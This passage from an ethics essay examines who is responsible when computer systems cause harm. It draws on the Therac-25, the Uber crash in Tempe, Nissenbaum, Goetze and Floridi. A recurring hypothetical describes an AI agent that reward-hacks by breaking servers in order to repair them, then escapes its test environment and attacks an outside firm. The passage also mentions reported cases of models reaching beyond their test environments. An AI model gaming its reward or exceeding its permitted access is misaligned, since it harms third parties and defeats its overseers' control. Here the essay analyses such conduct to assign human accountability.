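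Leveson and Turner describe the neglected duties in detail. They list four contributing factors: management that had no procedure for following up reported incidents, overconfidence in software combined with the removal of interlocks, software engineering that was presumably below an acceptable standard, and unrealistic risk assessments that people trusted too much. They also say the physicist's first phone call should have led to an extensive investigation, and the first lawsuit to an immediate response. Their discussion of "the fixing of responsibility" is about how to divide it between manufacturers and government, and they worry that overly strict standards would shift too much of it to the government.

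In identifying these unmet obligations, Leveson and Turner were doing what Gotterbarn recommends, and they did it more thoroughly than he does himself.

Gotterbarn has a better case for complaining that they never say who owed the patients an answer, though this is partly because they couldn't find out enough. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, that there was never an official investigation. In one lawsuit, AECL employees could tell the lawyers nothing about the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before he could testify. It is still unknown whether he was careless, badly trained or left to do several people's work alone, so it is hard to say how much blame he deserves. It is much easier to say that AECL should have had someone else check his code, and that whoever received complaints should have followed them up. The case supports Gotterbarn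 on this point, because people can establish that a duty was not met even when they know too little to decide how much blame each person deserves.

### Stieb's critique

Stieb (2008), in *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, defends programmers against this view. He attacks two claims he finds in the literature. One is that computing professionals are responsible for an undisclosed list of "undesirable events" connected with their work. The other is that they could avoid most or all computer disasters if they truly understood responsibility. He calls these ideals vague, counterproductive and impossible.

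AI research illustrates the complaint about vagueness. A researcher who improves a language model may affect translators' pay, students' homework and the demand for electricity. If she has to care for all the consequences of her work, she cannot tell which of these she must deal with or when she has done enough, whereas with a specification she would at least know when she had finished.

Stieb also argues that positive responsibility turns ethics into a kind of altruism, in which satisfying social needs becomes mandatory. He defends self-interest, by which he means roughly what Aristotle meant by a good life (one that is full, active and guided by reason and virtue) rather than greed. He worries that a duty to satisfy social needs has no natural limit, because another group could always benefit from a bit more of an engineer's time. In the accounting case, Fred's company has delivered what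 the contract asked for, but Gotterbarn still wants it to lobby senior officials on behalf of the taxpayers.

Even an engineer who accepted that burden would need to know what society needs. People disagree about this, and Stieb argues that nobody has the authority to impose their own version. Gotterbarn says the professional has obligations to the client, the users and the taxpayers. But a cheaper accounting system might save taxpayers money by making some clerks redundant, and an engineer who settled that conflict by her own judgment would be making a political decision that no one chose her to make. The worry is at least as serious for AI. One researcher may believe that the public urgently needs better medical systems, while another believes that it needs developers to slow down. Each could sincerely claim to be serving society, and a duty to serve society gives neither a reason to defer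 to the other.

Finally, Stieb argues that the idea doesn't effectively change computing practice, and that it confuses two senses of "good engineer", efficient and moral. An engineer can certainly be either without the other. A kind and honest engineer, for example, can write software that crashes every hour. On this view, Joanne's screens were badly designed, but Gotterbarn has no reason to treat that as a moral fault.

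### The replies, and Stieb's answer

Three replies appeared in the same journal that year: *Once More Unto the Breach* (Gotterbarn, 2008), *Critiquing a critique* (Miller, 2008) and *It is Not All Straw, But it Can Catch Fire* (Huff, 2008). According to Stieb's summary, Gotterbarn denied holding the view that Stieb had attacked. Miller thought the critique still raised significant questions about the goals of the profession, the right attitude towards bugs and the public good. He and Loui had already written, in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007), that computing professionals have obligations to the public as well as to clients and employers.

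Chuck Huff called Stieb's critique a "profitable misreading". He thought it reflected the "moral ecology" (roughly, the values by which an organisation works) of organisations that care narrowly about financial success. He also thought one could show that other ecologies, driven by customers or by quality, are more important. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, an online collection, explains that finance-driven companies give out praise and blame differently from customer-driven or quality-driven ones, and that communication between their managers and engineers predictably breaks down.

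Stieb replied in 2009 that the inflated reading of positive responsibility persists even though Gotterbarn explicitly rejects it. He added that this reading does not belong to any one moral ecology, and that no one can show that one ecology matters more than the others.

Gotterbarn's 2001 paper supports Stieb's reading more than Gotterbarn's denial suggests. Gotterbarn opens the paper with several disasters and ends it by writing that these clearly would not have occurred if practitioners had adopted the positive sense of responsibility. That is a weaker claim than one about "most if not all" computer disasters, but it is still more than he can show. It is plausible for a 1991 telephone outage, which happened after someone changed three lines of a huge program and nobody tested the change because it seemed insignificant. It is less plausible for two deaths in 1986 from what he calls a computer-controlled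 X-ray machine, evidently the Therac-25, because a conscientious programmer who had never learned about race conditions could have written the same code.

Stieb also seems right that Huff's ranking of moral ecologies needs an argument. But the duty to follow up a report that a machine is burning patients doesn't depend on the ranking, because even a company devoted entirely to profit has that duty.

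### What survives

The charge of vagueness holds against a duty to care about all consequences, but not against more specific duties. Computing for Sustainability's *computing ethics meet computing sustainability* (2007) describes one attempt at a procedure, the Software Development Impact Statement, which Gotterbarn developed with Simon Rogerson from 28 codes of ethics. Developers use it to identify the ethical issues in a project and find ways to reduce its possible harms. Leveson and Turner are more specific still. They advise engineers to keep designs simple, test each part of the software as well as the whole, and build in records that show what went wrong. Someone can check whether an engineer has done these things.

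Stieb's objection to altruism works against the demand to maximise good effects, but not against the duty to avoid injuring people. Ordinary plumbers have that duty, and nobody would call it altruism. The programmer owed the same duty to the patient on the X-ray table.

The disagreement about social needs is harder to set aside. It doesn't matter when the harm is overdosing patients, since hardly anyone disputes that this is bad, but people do disagree when a decision about safety also involves benefits, as it often does. Leveson and Turner concede that deciding when to forbid a medical device that is also saving lives raises ethical and political issues that science and engineering can't settle alone. The same is true of deciding whether to release a powerful AI model. Stieb's objection is a good reason for an individual researcher not to settle such questions privately, but it doesn't justify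 withholding what she knows about the risks from the people who have to settle them, who if anything need it more.

His distinction between efficient and moral engineering is sound in general, but it matters less where mistakes injure people. Skipping the tests on a radiation machine is bad engineering, and it is also morally wrong because it may injure someone. Exemplary computing professionals don't seem to separate the two either. When Huff and Furchert (2014) interviewed some of them and asked about principles, they mentioned such things as quality, openness and finding out what people need. *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing*, a paper by Huff and Rogerson, likewise describes a group of "craftspeople" whose moral values were already part of their technical expertise. Because the researchers chose exemplary subjects, these studies show that good engineering and moral concern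 can go together, but not how often they do.

The same interviews give some support to Stieb's claim that the idea doesn't change practice. None of Huff and Furchert's interviewees mentioned a code of ethics, although some had helped to write one. Gotterbarn's 2001 paper contains no evidence that people who adopt the positive sense of responsibility build safer systems.

### Competent work to an agreed specification

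Someone on Stieb's side could replace Gotterbarn's duty with a narrower one. On this view, an AI researcher owes it to her employer or client to do competent work to an agreed specification and to report honestly whether the result meets it. She is responsible for her own errors, but she has no duty to work out what society needs. If she wants to campaign for safer AI, she can do that as a citizen.

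This duty demands more than it may seem to. Suppose the specification in the server case called for an agent that repairs faulty servers. An agent that breaks servers in order to repair them doesn't meet that specification, so the researcher failed at her job even on the narrower view. A competent person in her position would check whether the reward can reinforce the wrong behavior, document her choices, and tell the manager which tests she hasn't run.

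The narrower duty is inadequate when the specification itself is wrong. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all, since most computer-related accidents up to then had come from errors in the requirements, such as an omission or a situation that nobody had planned for. A programmer who only promises to meet the requirements will reproduce these errors, as the programmer of the X-ray device did. The narrower duty could also excuse the colleague in the server case, if he was told to build an environment in which the agent could download software and nobody mentioned outsiders. The problem is larger in AI than in ordinary software, because a researcher's instructions may be no more precise than "make the agent better at repairs". She then writes the reward and chooses the tests, so she largely writes the specification that she is supposed to follow.

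An agreement between a researcher and her employer also cannot cancel the claims of people outside it, such as the accounting firm, which never consented to the specification. The narrower duty therefore needs to count raising the alarm as part of competent work when following the specification would foreseeably injure someone. Stieb could accept this change without giving up much, because it requires no theory of social needs and no altruism beyond what the plumber already owes. The amended duty would cover the X-ray device, the missile launcher and the ignored complaints about the Therac-25. Gotterbarn would still want more, including advice on a product's wider effects on society and an effort to maximise its benefits. His only basis for those further duties is the professional's pledge, so a researcher who never made the pledge can decline them.

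## The view that someone must answer even without fault

If everyone in the server case had been careful but the agent had still escaped through a flaw that no reasonable check would have found, nobody would be to blame. The owner of the accounting firm would probably still think somebody owed her an explanation and some help. Answerability is the obligation to explain one's decisions and respond to those harmed, whether or not one is to blame.

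Helen Nissenbaum, Trystan Goetze and Luciano Floridi each argue that the makers of computer systems must answer for the harm their systems cause. Nissenbaum's view is the closest to ordinary blame, because she thinks that somebody is usually at fault and that people have stopped trying to find out who.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum set out her argument in 1994 and again in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it, and that an accountable person steps forward to answer for it. She feared that computers were making people less likely to step forward, partly because they were honestly puzzled about who was at fault and partly because some preferred not to find out. She named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*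 (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes how each one works in machine learning.

One barrier is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum found it at several levels: no single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate parts, the software depends on other people's software, and the hardware may be faulty too. Machine learning adds another level, because a small company may build its product on a model that a large company trained for general use, and many people worked on that model too. If the product treats some customers unfairly, the fault may lie with the large company for not saying what its model was unsuitable for, or with the small one for not checking. Agents involve still more parties. Happe and colleagues count model providers, developers of the surrounding software, deployers and users among those who share responsibility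 for a hacking agent. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can work on. They suggest auditing each stage of development separately, so that investigators can connect a harm to its source.

Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. Nissenbaum complained that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because a statistical model will make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can say they expected the remaining errors if it does equally well in clinics, and can blame a bug if it does much worse, although the real reason may be that they tested it on the wrong patients. But even when the errors are expected, somebody decided that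 94% was good enough. Developers of agents can similarly call reward hacking a known limitation of reinforcement learning, but knowing about it gives them a reason to check for it.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet helps to cause a death but intends nothing. The company in the server case could announce that its agent "went rogue" and never mention who wrote the reward. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version in which developers blame mathematics. Northpointe, whose software estimates whether defendants will reoffend, answered a charge of bias by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. That may be so, but the company could still have explained why it preferred one definition. Developers can also blame chance. Changing the order of the training examples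 can noticeably alter how well a model detects tumours, so a missed tumour may look like bad luck, but the developers could have trained the model several times and compared the results.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while using licence terms to deny liability for what the products did. AI companies can do the same when they cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues add that some manufacturers shift blame to the user, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system as an example.

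The problem of many hands can puzzle an honest investigator, whereas the other three barriers are mostly things that people say or sign to avoid an investigation. Cooper and colleagues offer some evidence that such habits can change. Computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination by their models as a bug or an unavoidable feature of the mathematics, but many of them came to expect each other to correct it. However, much of this work consisted of better training methods, which raised the standard for models but didn't give the people harmed by earlier models anyone to complain to.

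### Separating answers from compensation

Nissenbaum wanted the field to adopt an explicit standard of care and software producers to face strict liability, meaning legal liability for harm without proof of fault. She also wanted people to distinguish accountability from liability to compensate. Cooper and colleagues use "accountable" for people who step forward to answer for a harm and "liable" for those who step forward to pay for it.

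The separation matters because compensation has a limit. If the company's insurer covers all of the accounting firm's losses, the firm can't claim any more money, and everyone else involved may feel that the matter is closed. But the insurer can't tell the firm why the agent attacked it. The firm also still needs an explanation from the manager after the researcher has given one, since they know different things. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly warns that focusing only on who has to compensate whom overlooks useful aspects of responsibility.

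Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's view with the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever has the standing to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. It might be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the injured person. What companies often call accountability can leave out the people with the most standing. The researcher might answer every question at her employer's internal review while the accounting firm, which has a better claim to be in the forum, is told nothing.

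Nissenbaum's scheme works well for the original server case, where someone was at fault. In the version where everyone was careful, strict liability would still compensate the firm. But her kind of accountability starts from fault, so it gives nobody a reason to offer an explanation.

### Goetze's argument from moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, tries to supply that reason. Goetze accepts Matthias's conclusion that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system does harm, and criticises earlier writers, including Nissenbaum and Gotterbarn, for working around the problem. Strict liability settles who pays, but not how anyone should judge or treat that person. Blaming the machine is pointless, and retraining it doesn't hold anyone responsible. Professional codes can assign responsibility to engineers, but engineers may fairly ask why it should be theirs.

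Goetze's own argument has roughly these steps:

1. When an autonomous system does harm, it may be that no human meets the conditions for blame.
2. People can still have duties because of what someone or something else did. This is vicarious responsibility.
3. They have such duties when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's begins. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement.
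4. Computing professionals are entangled with the systems they build, because their choices helped to determine how those systems respond.
5. So they should take responsibility for the harm, even if they are not to blame for it.

Goetze supports the second step with the example of a family dinner at which a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do this, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Dog owners are in a similar position when their dog bites someone. Goetze also borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people should tell the driver that he is not to blame, but there would be something wrong with him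 if he felt no worse than a bystander did.

The fourth step relies on the fact that engineers make choices about training even when a system learns its own behaviour. The server agent's maker can't say exactly how much of the attack came from her choices, and Goetze holds that she is entangled with the attack because of this uncertainty.

Taking responsibility means accepting some of the duties that a blameworthy person would have had. The researcher would explain to the firm what her reward counted and how the agent escaped. She would apologise, try to have the records restored or paid for, and change both the agent and the way her team tests agents. In a post on the Blog of the APA about automated decisions such as loan approvals, Goetze goes further and asks makers and users to replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain. That is reasonable for loans, but applied to all uses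 it would rule out nearly every large language model.

A researcher can't do all of this alone. Parents seldom need anyone's permission to apologise, but her employer owns the agent, controls the money and may forbid her to talk to the firm. Her duty may therefore be only to give her employer an honest account and press it to pass that on to the firm. This is less than Goetze describes, but more than she would owe if most excuses were accepted.

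*Mind the Gap* differs from proposals that make taking responsibility voluntary. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* develops John Danaher's idea of "responsibilisation", in which people take on the responsibility that a gap has left unassigned. One of its cases is a radiologist who defers to an AI system that she can't fully understand. If taking responsibility were only generous, everyone else could decline and leave the whole burden to conscientious people. Goetze replies that strong entanglement creates an obligation to take responsibility, so refusing can be a further wrong. Weak entanglement creates only a reason, which other reasons may outweigh.

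### Why the researcher?

A child has only a few parents, but a frontier model has hundreds of makers, as well as owners and users. Goetze does not claim that only the makers are entangled with a system. The officers and politicians who authorise an autonomous weapon are too, as are the bank employees who run a system for judging loans. On this reasoning, a customer who gives an agent a task and decides which of her files it can open should answer for those choices.

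Goetze gives two reasons for expecting something distinctive from computing professionals. Their choices are embedded in how the system behaves, and they are in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. But Goetze criticises professional codes for offering little more than the second reason to explain why they single out engineers. If that reason is not enough for the codes, it is not enough here either, so the argument depends mostly on the embedded choices.

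Those choices distinguish the researcher from a shareholder. Goetze doesn't discuss shareholders, but he says employees and citizens can be entangled with their organisations' actions, so owning part of the company might create a weak link. Still, a shareholder did not choose the reward and has nothing to explain about it. She does profit from the agent, which is a good reason for her to share the cost of compensation through the company. Nissenbaum's distinction is useful here because the owners can pay while the people who made the decisions explain them.

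The argument is weaker on how much each maker owes. Goetze measures the strength of an entanglement by how important the connection is to a person's identity, which suits parents but gives strange results in a laboratory. A junior engineer who made a minor contribution and is proud of her profession would owe more than a senior colleague who designed the reward and sees the work as just a job. A more sensible measure would be how much a person's choices shaped the system. Goetze's point about embedded choices supports this measure better than the point about identity does.

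In many real cases, including the original server case, a researcher whose choices shaped the system that much is simply to blame, and no special theory is needed. But a careful researcher may have shaped an agent's behaviour more than anyone else and still have had no way of foreseeing what it would do.

### Floridi's responsibility for everyone

Floridi (2016) does not rely on a special connection. In *Faultless responsibility*, he considers harms caused by many actions that are each morally neutral. He argues that traditional ethics overlooks these harms because it concentrates on intentions, and intentions don't add up the way causes do. If Alice intends *a*, Bob intends *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob intended *C*. If blame requires intention, nobody is to blame for *C*. Floridi proposes starting from whoever or whatever was affected and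 asking whether they are worse off.

Floridi's method borrows from backpropagation, a procedure used to train neural networks that works backwards from an error in the output to adjust the connections that produced it. He treats a group of people, perhaps with some software among them, as such a network. Someone identifies the harm, then everyone who causally contributed to it. By default, each of them is equally and fully responsible, whatever they intended. The group then changes what it does and repeats the process until the result is acceptable. A person can escape the default by showing that she was not involved, and in some circumstances people may bear different degrees of responsibility.

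The rule is meant more to prevent harm than to punish it, so everyone has to know about it in advance and know that the others do too. It might have helped in the original server case. If the researcher had known that she would be fully responsible for whatever the agent did, she would have had a strong reason to ask her colleague about the network.

Floridi illustrates the method with two Dutch court cases. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. In 1931 the same court had considered a case about a river where no more than three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up alongside, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not move so easily.

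The two cases support a different rule from the one Floridi states. All four boats were causally necessary for the offence, yet three were excused. The three differed from the cyclists in how easily they could have corrected the situation. Backpropagation doesn't adjust all connections equally either, since it changes each one according to how much that connection affected the error.

### Whether full responsibility for all can guide anyone

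Floridi answers several objections to his rule. One is that it is unfair to people who meant no harm. He replies that some responsibility is tragic, as when a person could have done nothing to prevent the outcome, and that in other cases the advance warning partly makes up for ignoring intentions. Another objection is that the rule is unrealistic. He replies that people already hold chief executives and generals responsible for mistakes they knew nothing about, and that it would be better to spread this responsibility across everyone involved.

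In the first reply, Floridi says the point is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. But he also calls the people in the network "blameable", and his cyclists have to pay a fine. This leaves it unclear whether a researcher who could not have prevented the harm would be asked for an explanation or penalized. It would be fair to ask her to explain, but hard to justify penalizing her.

He also admits that careful people may become too cautious, or leave, while reckless people rely on them. A cyclist, for example, might stop riding in pairs because a stranger could join at any moment. His remedies include extra responsibility for those who take excessive risks, pressure from colleagues, and responsibility in proportion to each person's ability to avoid the harm. In a footnote, he concedes that a successful executive is in a position to challenge an immoral proposal or resign, but a young employee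 may not be.

Even with these remedies, the default gives little guidance in a large laboratory. A cyclist can see the third rider arrive and knows that she can drop back. An engineer who helped to filter a model's training data two years before an accident may not know who later gave the model access to the internet. Telling her that she is fully responsible for everything the model does gives her nothing specific to do. She is more like the owner of a moored boat, and by the court's reasoning she should not bear the same liability as the person who granted the access. That reasoning would also help the toolmaker in Happe and colleagues' example, whose safeguards failed only against a model that did not exist when she built them.

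*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* proposes dividing the burden differently. People hold each other responsible in several ways, including criminal penalties, compensation, damaged careers and public disapproval, and one person need not face all of them. After an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, the manufacturer might compensate the victims while the commander is denied promotion. In the original server case, the company could pay the firm, the manager could lose the authority to approve training runs, and the researcher could explain and redesign the reward. Each person would then know what she might have to answer for, which she would not under Floridi's default. The proposal still needs a way to decide who should face which consequence.

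### Whether victims would be satisfied

Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm caused by a machine but can find nobody who deserves it. One suggestion for filling the gap is command responsibility, which makes superiors answer for what happens under their authority. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that with automated cars, it is hard to say beforehand who is in command, because the companies that develop them often form loose networks with no clear hierarchy.

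Goetze accepts that people use blame to express resentment, tell wrongdoers that they behaved badly and push them to do better. Taking responsibility serves other needs. Injured people often need care, and most people find it disturbing when a harm goes unanswered. Goetze adds that when a victim has good reason to avoid the wrongdoer, help from someone else is preferable. This is plausible, though Goetze cites no studies of what victims want. Taking responsibility also leaves the wish for retribution unsatisfied. That seems right if nobody was at fault, because punishing a careful researcher would wrong her even if it comforted the firm's owner.

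The greater danger is that a company will offer a sympathetic apology to avoid an inquiry into fault. People who accept Goetze's view therefore still need Nissenbaum's suspicion of excuses before they conclude that nobody was to blame. An honest answer can also protect people who have not been hurt yet. When the hospital in Yakima asked about a possible Therac-25 overdose, a truthful reply about earlier complaints might have warned other hospitals before the overdoses in Tyler.

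## The view that responsibility lies with companies, not individual researchers

Goetze's researcher would need her employer's permission to explain the attack to the accounting firm, and probably her employer's money to repair the damage. This suggests a simpler view, on which the company, not the researcher, has the duty to make a system safe and is to blame if it neglects that duty. The researcher owes her employer honest and competent work. Executives at an AI company set the pace of work, the testing budget and the release date, so a researcher who wants another month of tests can only ask for it. The company also keeps the profits and can afford to compensate people, which few researchers could.

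Research on older disasters gives this view some support. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on studies of cases such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that somebody usually knew about the hazard beforehand and the organisation failed to act, though people mistake such events for freak accidents. Boeing, for example, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem because of business pressure. It told regulators that the subsystem had already worked in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots.

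More careful engineers would not have removed the business pressure. Kroll and colleagues therefore criticise much technical work on AI safety for "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to customers. But they chose their cases to illustrate organisational failings, so the cases can't show how often business pressure is the main cause of a disaster.

### What 272 experts thought

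Many experts on AI risk also assign most of the responsibility to companies, along with governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons and can change their own answers. The responses are anonymous, which makes participants less likely to defer to the most eminent among them. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

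The survey covered 24 risks from an existing catalogue, including discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, unemployment, and AI systems pursuing unintended goals. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Saeri and colleagues told them to consider whether each actor ought to lead efforts against the risk, had the skills and resources to do so, and contributed to the harm.

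Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most risks. Members of the public who are affected by AI but do not necessarily use it mostly received 2 or 3, and one expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The result for users is unclear, because Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high for many risks in another.

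These ratings are opinions, and the people who gave them may be unusually worried about AI. Some of them volunteered, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only a fifth took part. Saeri and colleagues also point out that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so better data would not settle it.

The study is less informative about researchers, because none of its seven categories separated them from their employers. A rating of 5 for developers could refer to the board, the person who wrote the reward function, or both. One expert rated developers highly "because they decide the model design, structure, critical parameters", and in practice researchers make many of those decisions. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where they write that engineers bear primary responsibility for prevention,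 together with manufacturers and regulators.

A company might not do what the experts expect of it, because if it slows down to make its models safer, it may fall behind competitors while the benefit goes to society at large. An executive can then cite market pressure as an excuse, much as a researcher can cite pressure from executives. This is one reason the experts wanted governments to share the responsibility.

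### What the companies have promised

In 2026 the leading companies backed two public statements about safety, and both mostly concern what companies should do. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. As National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, they agreed that every company developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

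1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The server company would have fallen short of the first layer, which specifically includes preventing models from hacking other systems. This was already a practical concern for the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

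Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The administration's AI task force later agreed deadlines with the companies. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* gives these as 31 December 2026 for the internal teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for the internal controls and board committees. He adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

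The ten Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December 2026, are broader. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI companies in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles without formally signing them. It also reports that there is no enforcement and no duty to report on progress.

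One principle is that those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. "Those who build" could mean researchers as well as companies. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), George Osborne of OpenAI similarly says that "those of us building this technology" must ensure that safety sets the pace. In the same article, John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, is more specific and wants engineers to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

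The Joint Commitment does only part of this. It assigns tasks to a team, an auditor and a board committee, but a company could appoint all three without deciding who may stop a training run.

Company responsibility can also be used to argue against outside control. At the September meeting in Scotland, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later he said that if the labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Shutting them down on that basis would require someone outside the labs to judge whether they had failed.

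### The crash in Tempe

Blaming individuals also seems unfair if the blame usually goes to whoever was closest to the accident and least able to prevent it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared this pattern to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly by hand.

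A March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is now a standard example. A test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed a safety driver to sit in the car and take over in an emergency, but she was not watching the road.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, use the official accident report and other sources to work out who contributed to the crash. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as different kinds of object. Each time, it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going, and its warning came late. Uber had deactivated an automated braking system and had not properly assessed the risks of its experimental car. It also did too little to check that its drivers were paying attention, although people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop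 concentrating. Regulators had little control over such tests.

In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, so no court decided whether any of these failings made it liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits this case only in part. The driver could have braked, and watching the road was her job, so some of the blame was fair. It seems unfair that only she was prosecuted when Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely and left her as almost the last protection against it.

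The case is a weaker reason to excuse the researchers who built the car's software. They were not as close to the accident as the driver, and Ryan and colleagues could not include them as individuals because public reports don't name them. The driver took blame that might otherwise have gone to engineers as well as executives. Elish's argument is therefore a good reason to look beyond the driver, but not to ignore the individuals inside the company.

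A researcher can still end up in the driver's position. Suppose the manager in the server case had told the colleague to "keep an eye on" the agent overnight, while it wrote thousands of lines to its log every minute. If the colleague missed the attack, the company could say that a human had been supervising. The Dumfries House Principles address a similar problem when people use AI to help decide whether to convict someone or deny them care. They require a person to actually make the decision rather than sign it as a formality.

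Ryan and colleagues hesitate to treat even Uber's poor risk assessment as voluntary. Staff were under pressure to deliver because they feared for the future of their division, and the organisation discouraged them from raising safety concerns. This partly excuses the engineers, but it is a weak excuse for the people who ran the division, since discouraging employees from speaking up was a failing of the organisation.

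### How much power do researchers have?

If researchers have as little power as the company view suggests, it would be unfair to expect much of them. However, in studies of how practitioners see their own responsibility, many say they are constrained but not powerless.

In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies, ranging from small firms to multinationals. All six agreed that considering ethics was useful but said that their development practices did not take it into account. One of them, who worked on medical AI, said that strict regulation already settled most such questions, so "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less". This is a possible drawback of giving institutions all the responsibility. Vakkuri and colleagues also observe that company policy still leaves small decisions to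 individual developers.

Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted some responsibility but assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, to users, and to systems that changed after release. In *It's about Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because of their employers' incentives or their own insecure positions.

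None of these studies focused on companies that build frontier models. Researchers there may have more influence, since their skills are scarce and they know things about the systems that executives don't. They may also have more to lose if much of their pay is in shares.

A researcher may doubt that refusing would achieve anything, because her employer could give the work to someone else. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, replies that someone else *might* do it, or might not. A replacement may take months to find and may raise the same objection. Even if the employer is certain to find one, that mostly affects whether refusing (or resigning in protest) would prevent the harm. It doesn't make it acceptable for her to write a reward function she knows is dangerous.

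Employees who act together are harder to replace. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Executives control a company's pace, which single researchers usually don't. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and later that month he signed the Joint Commitment. The similar titles don't show that the letter persuaded him, and none of the Joint Commitment's four layers of control limits how fast a company may go.

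### Who can safely report a danger

A researcher who can't persuade her manager may be able to tell someone else, but the law protects only some of those who do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

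The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her employer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

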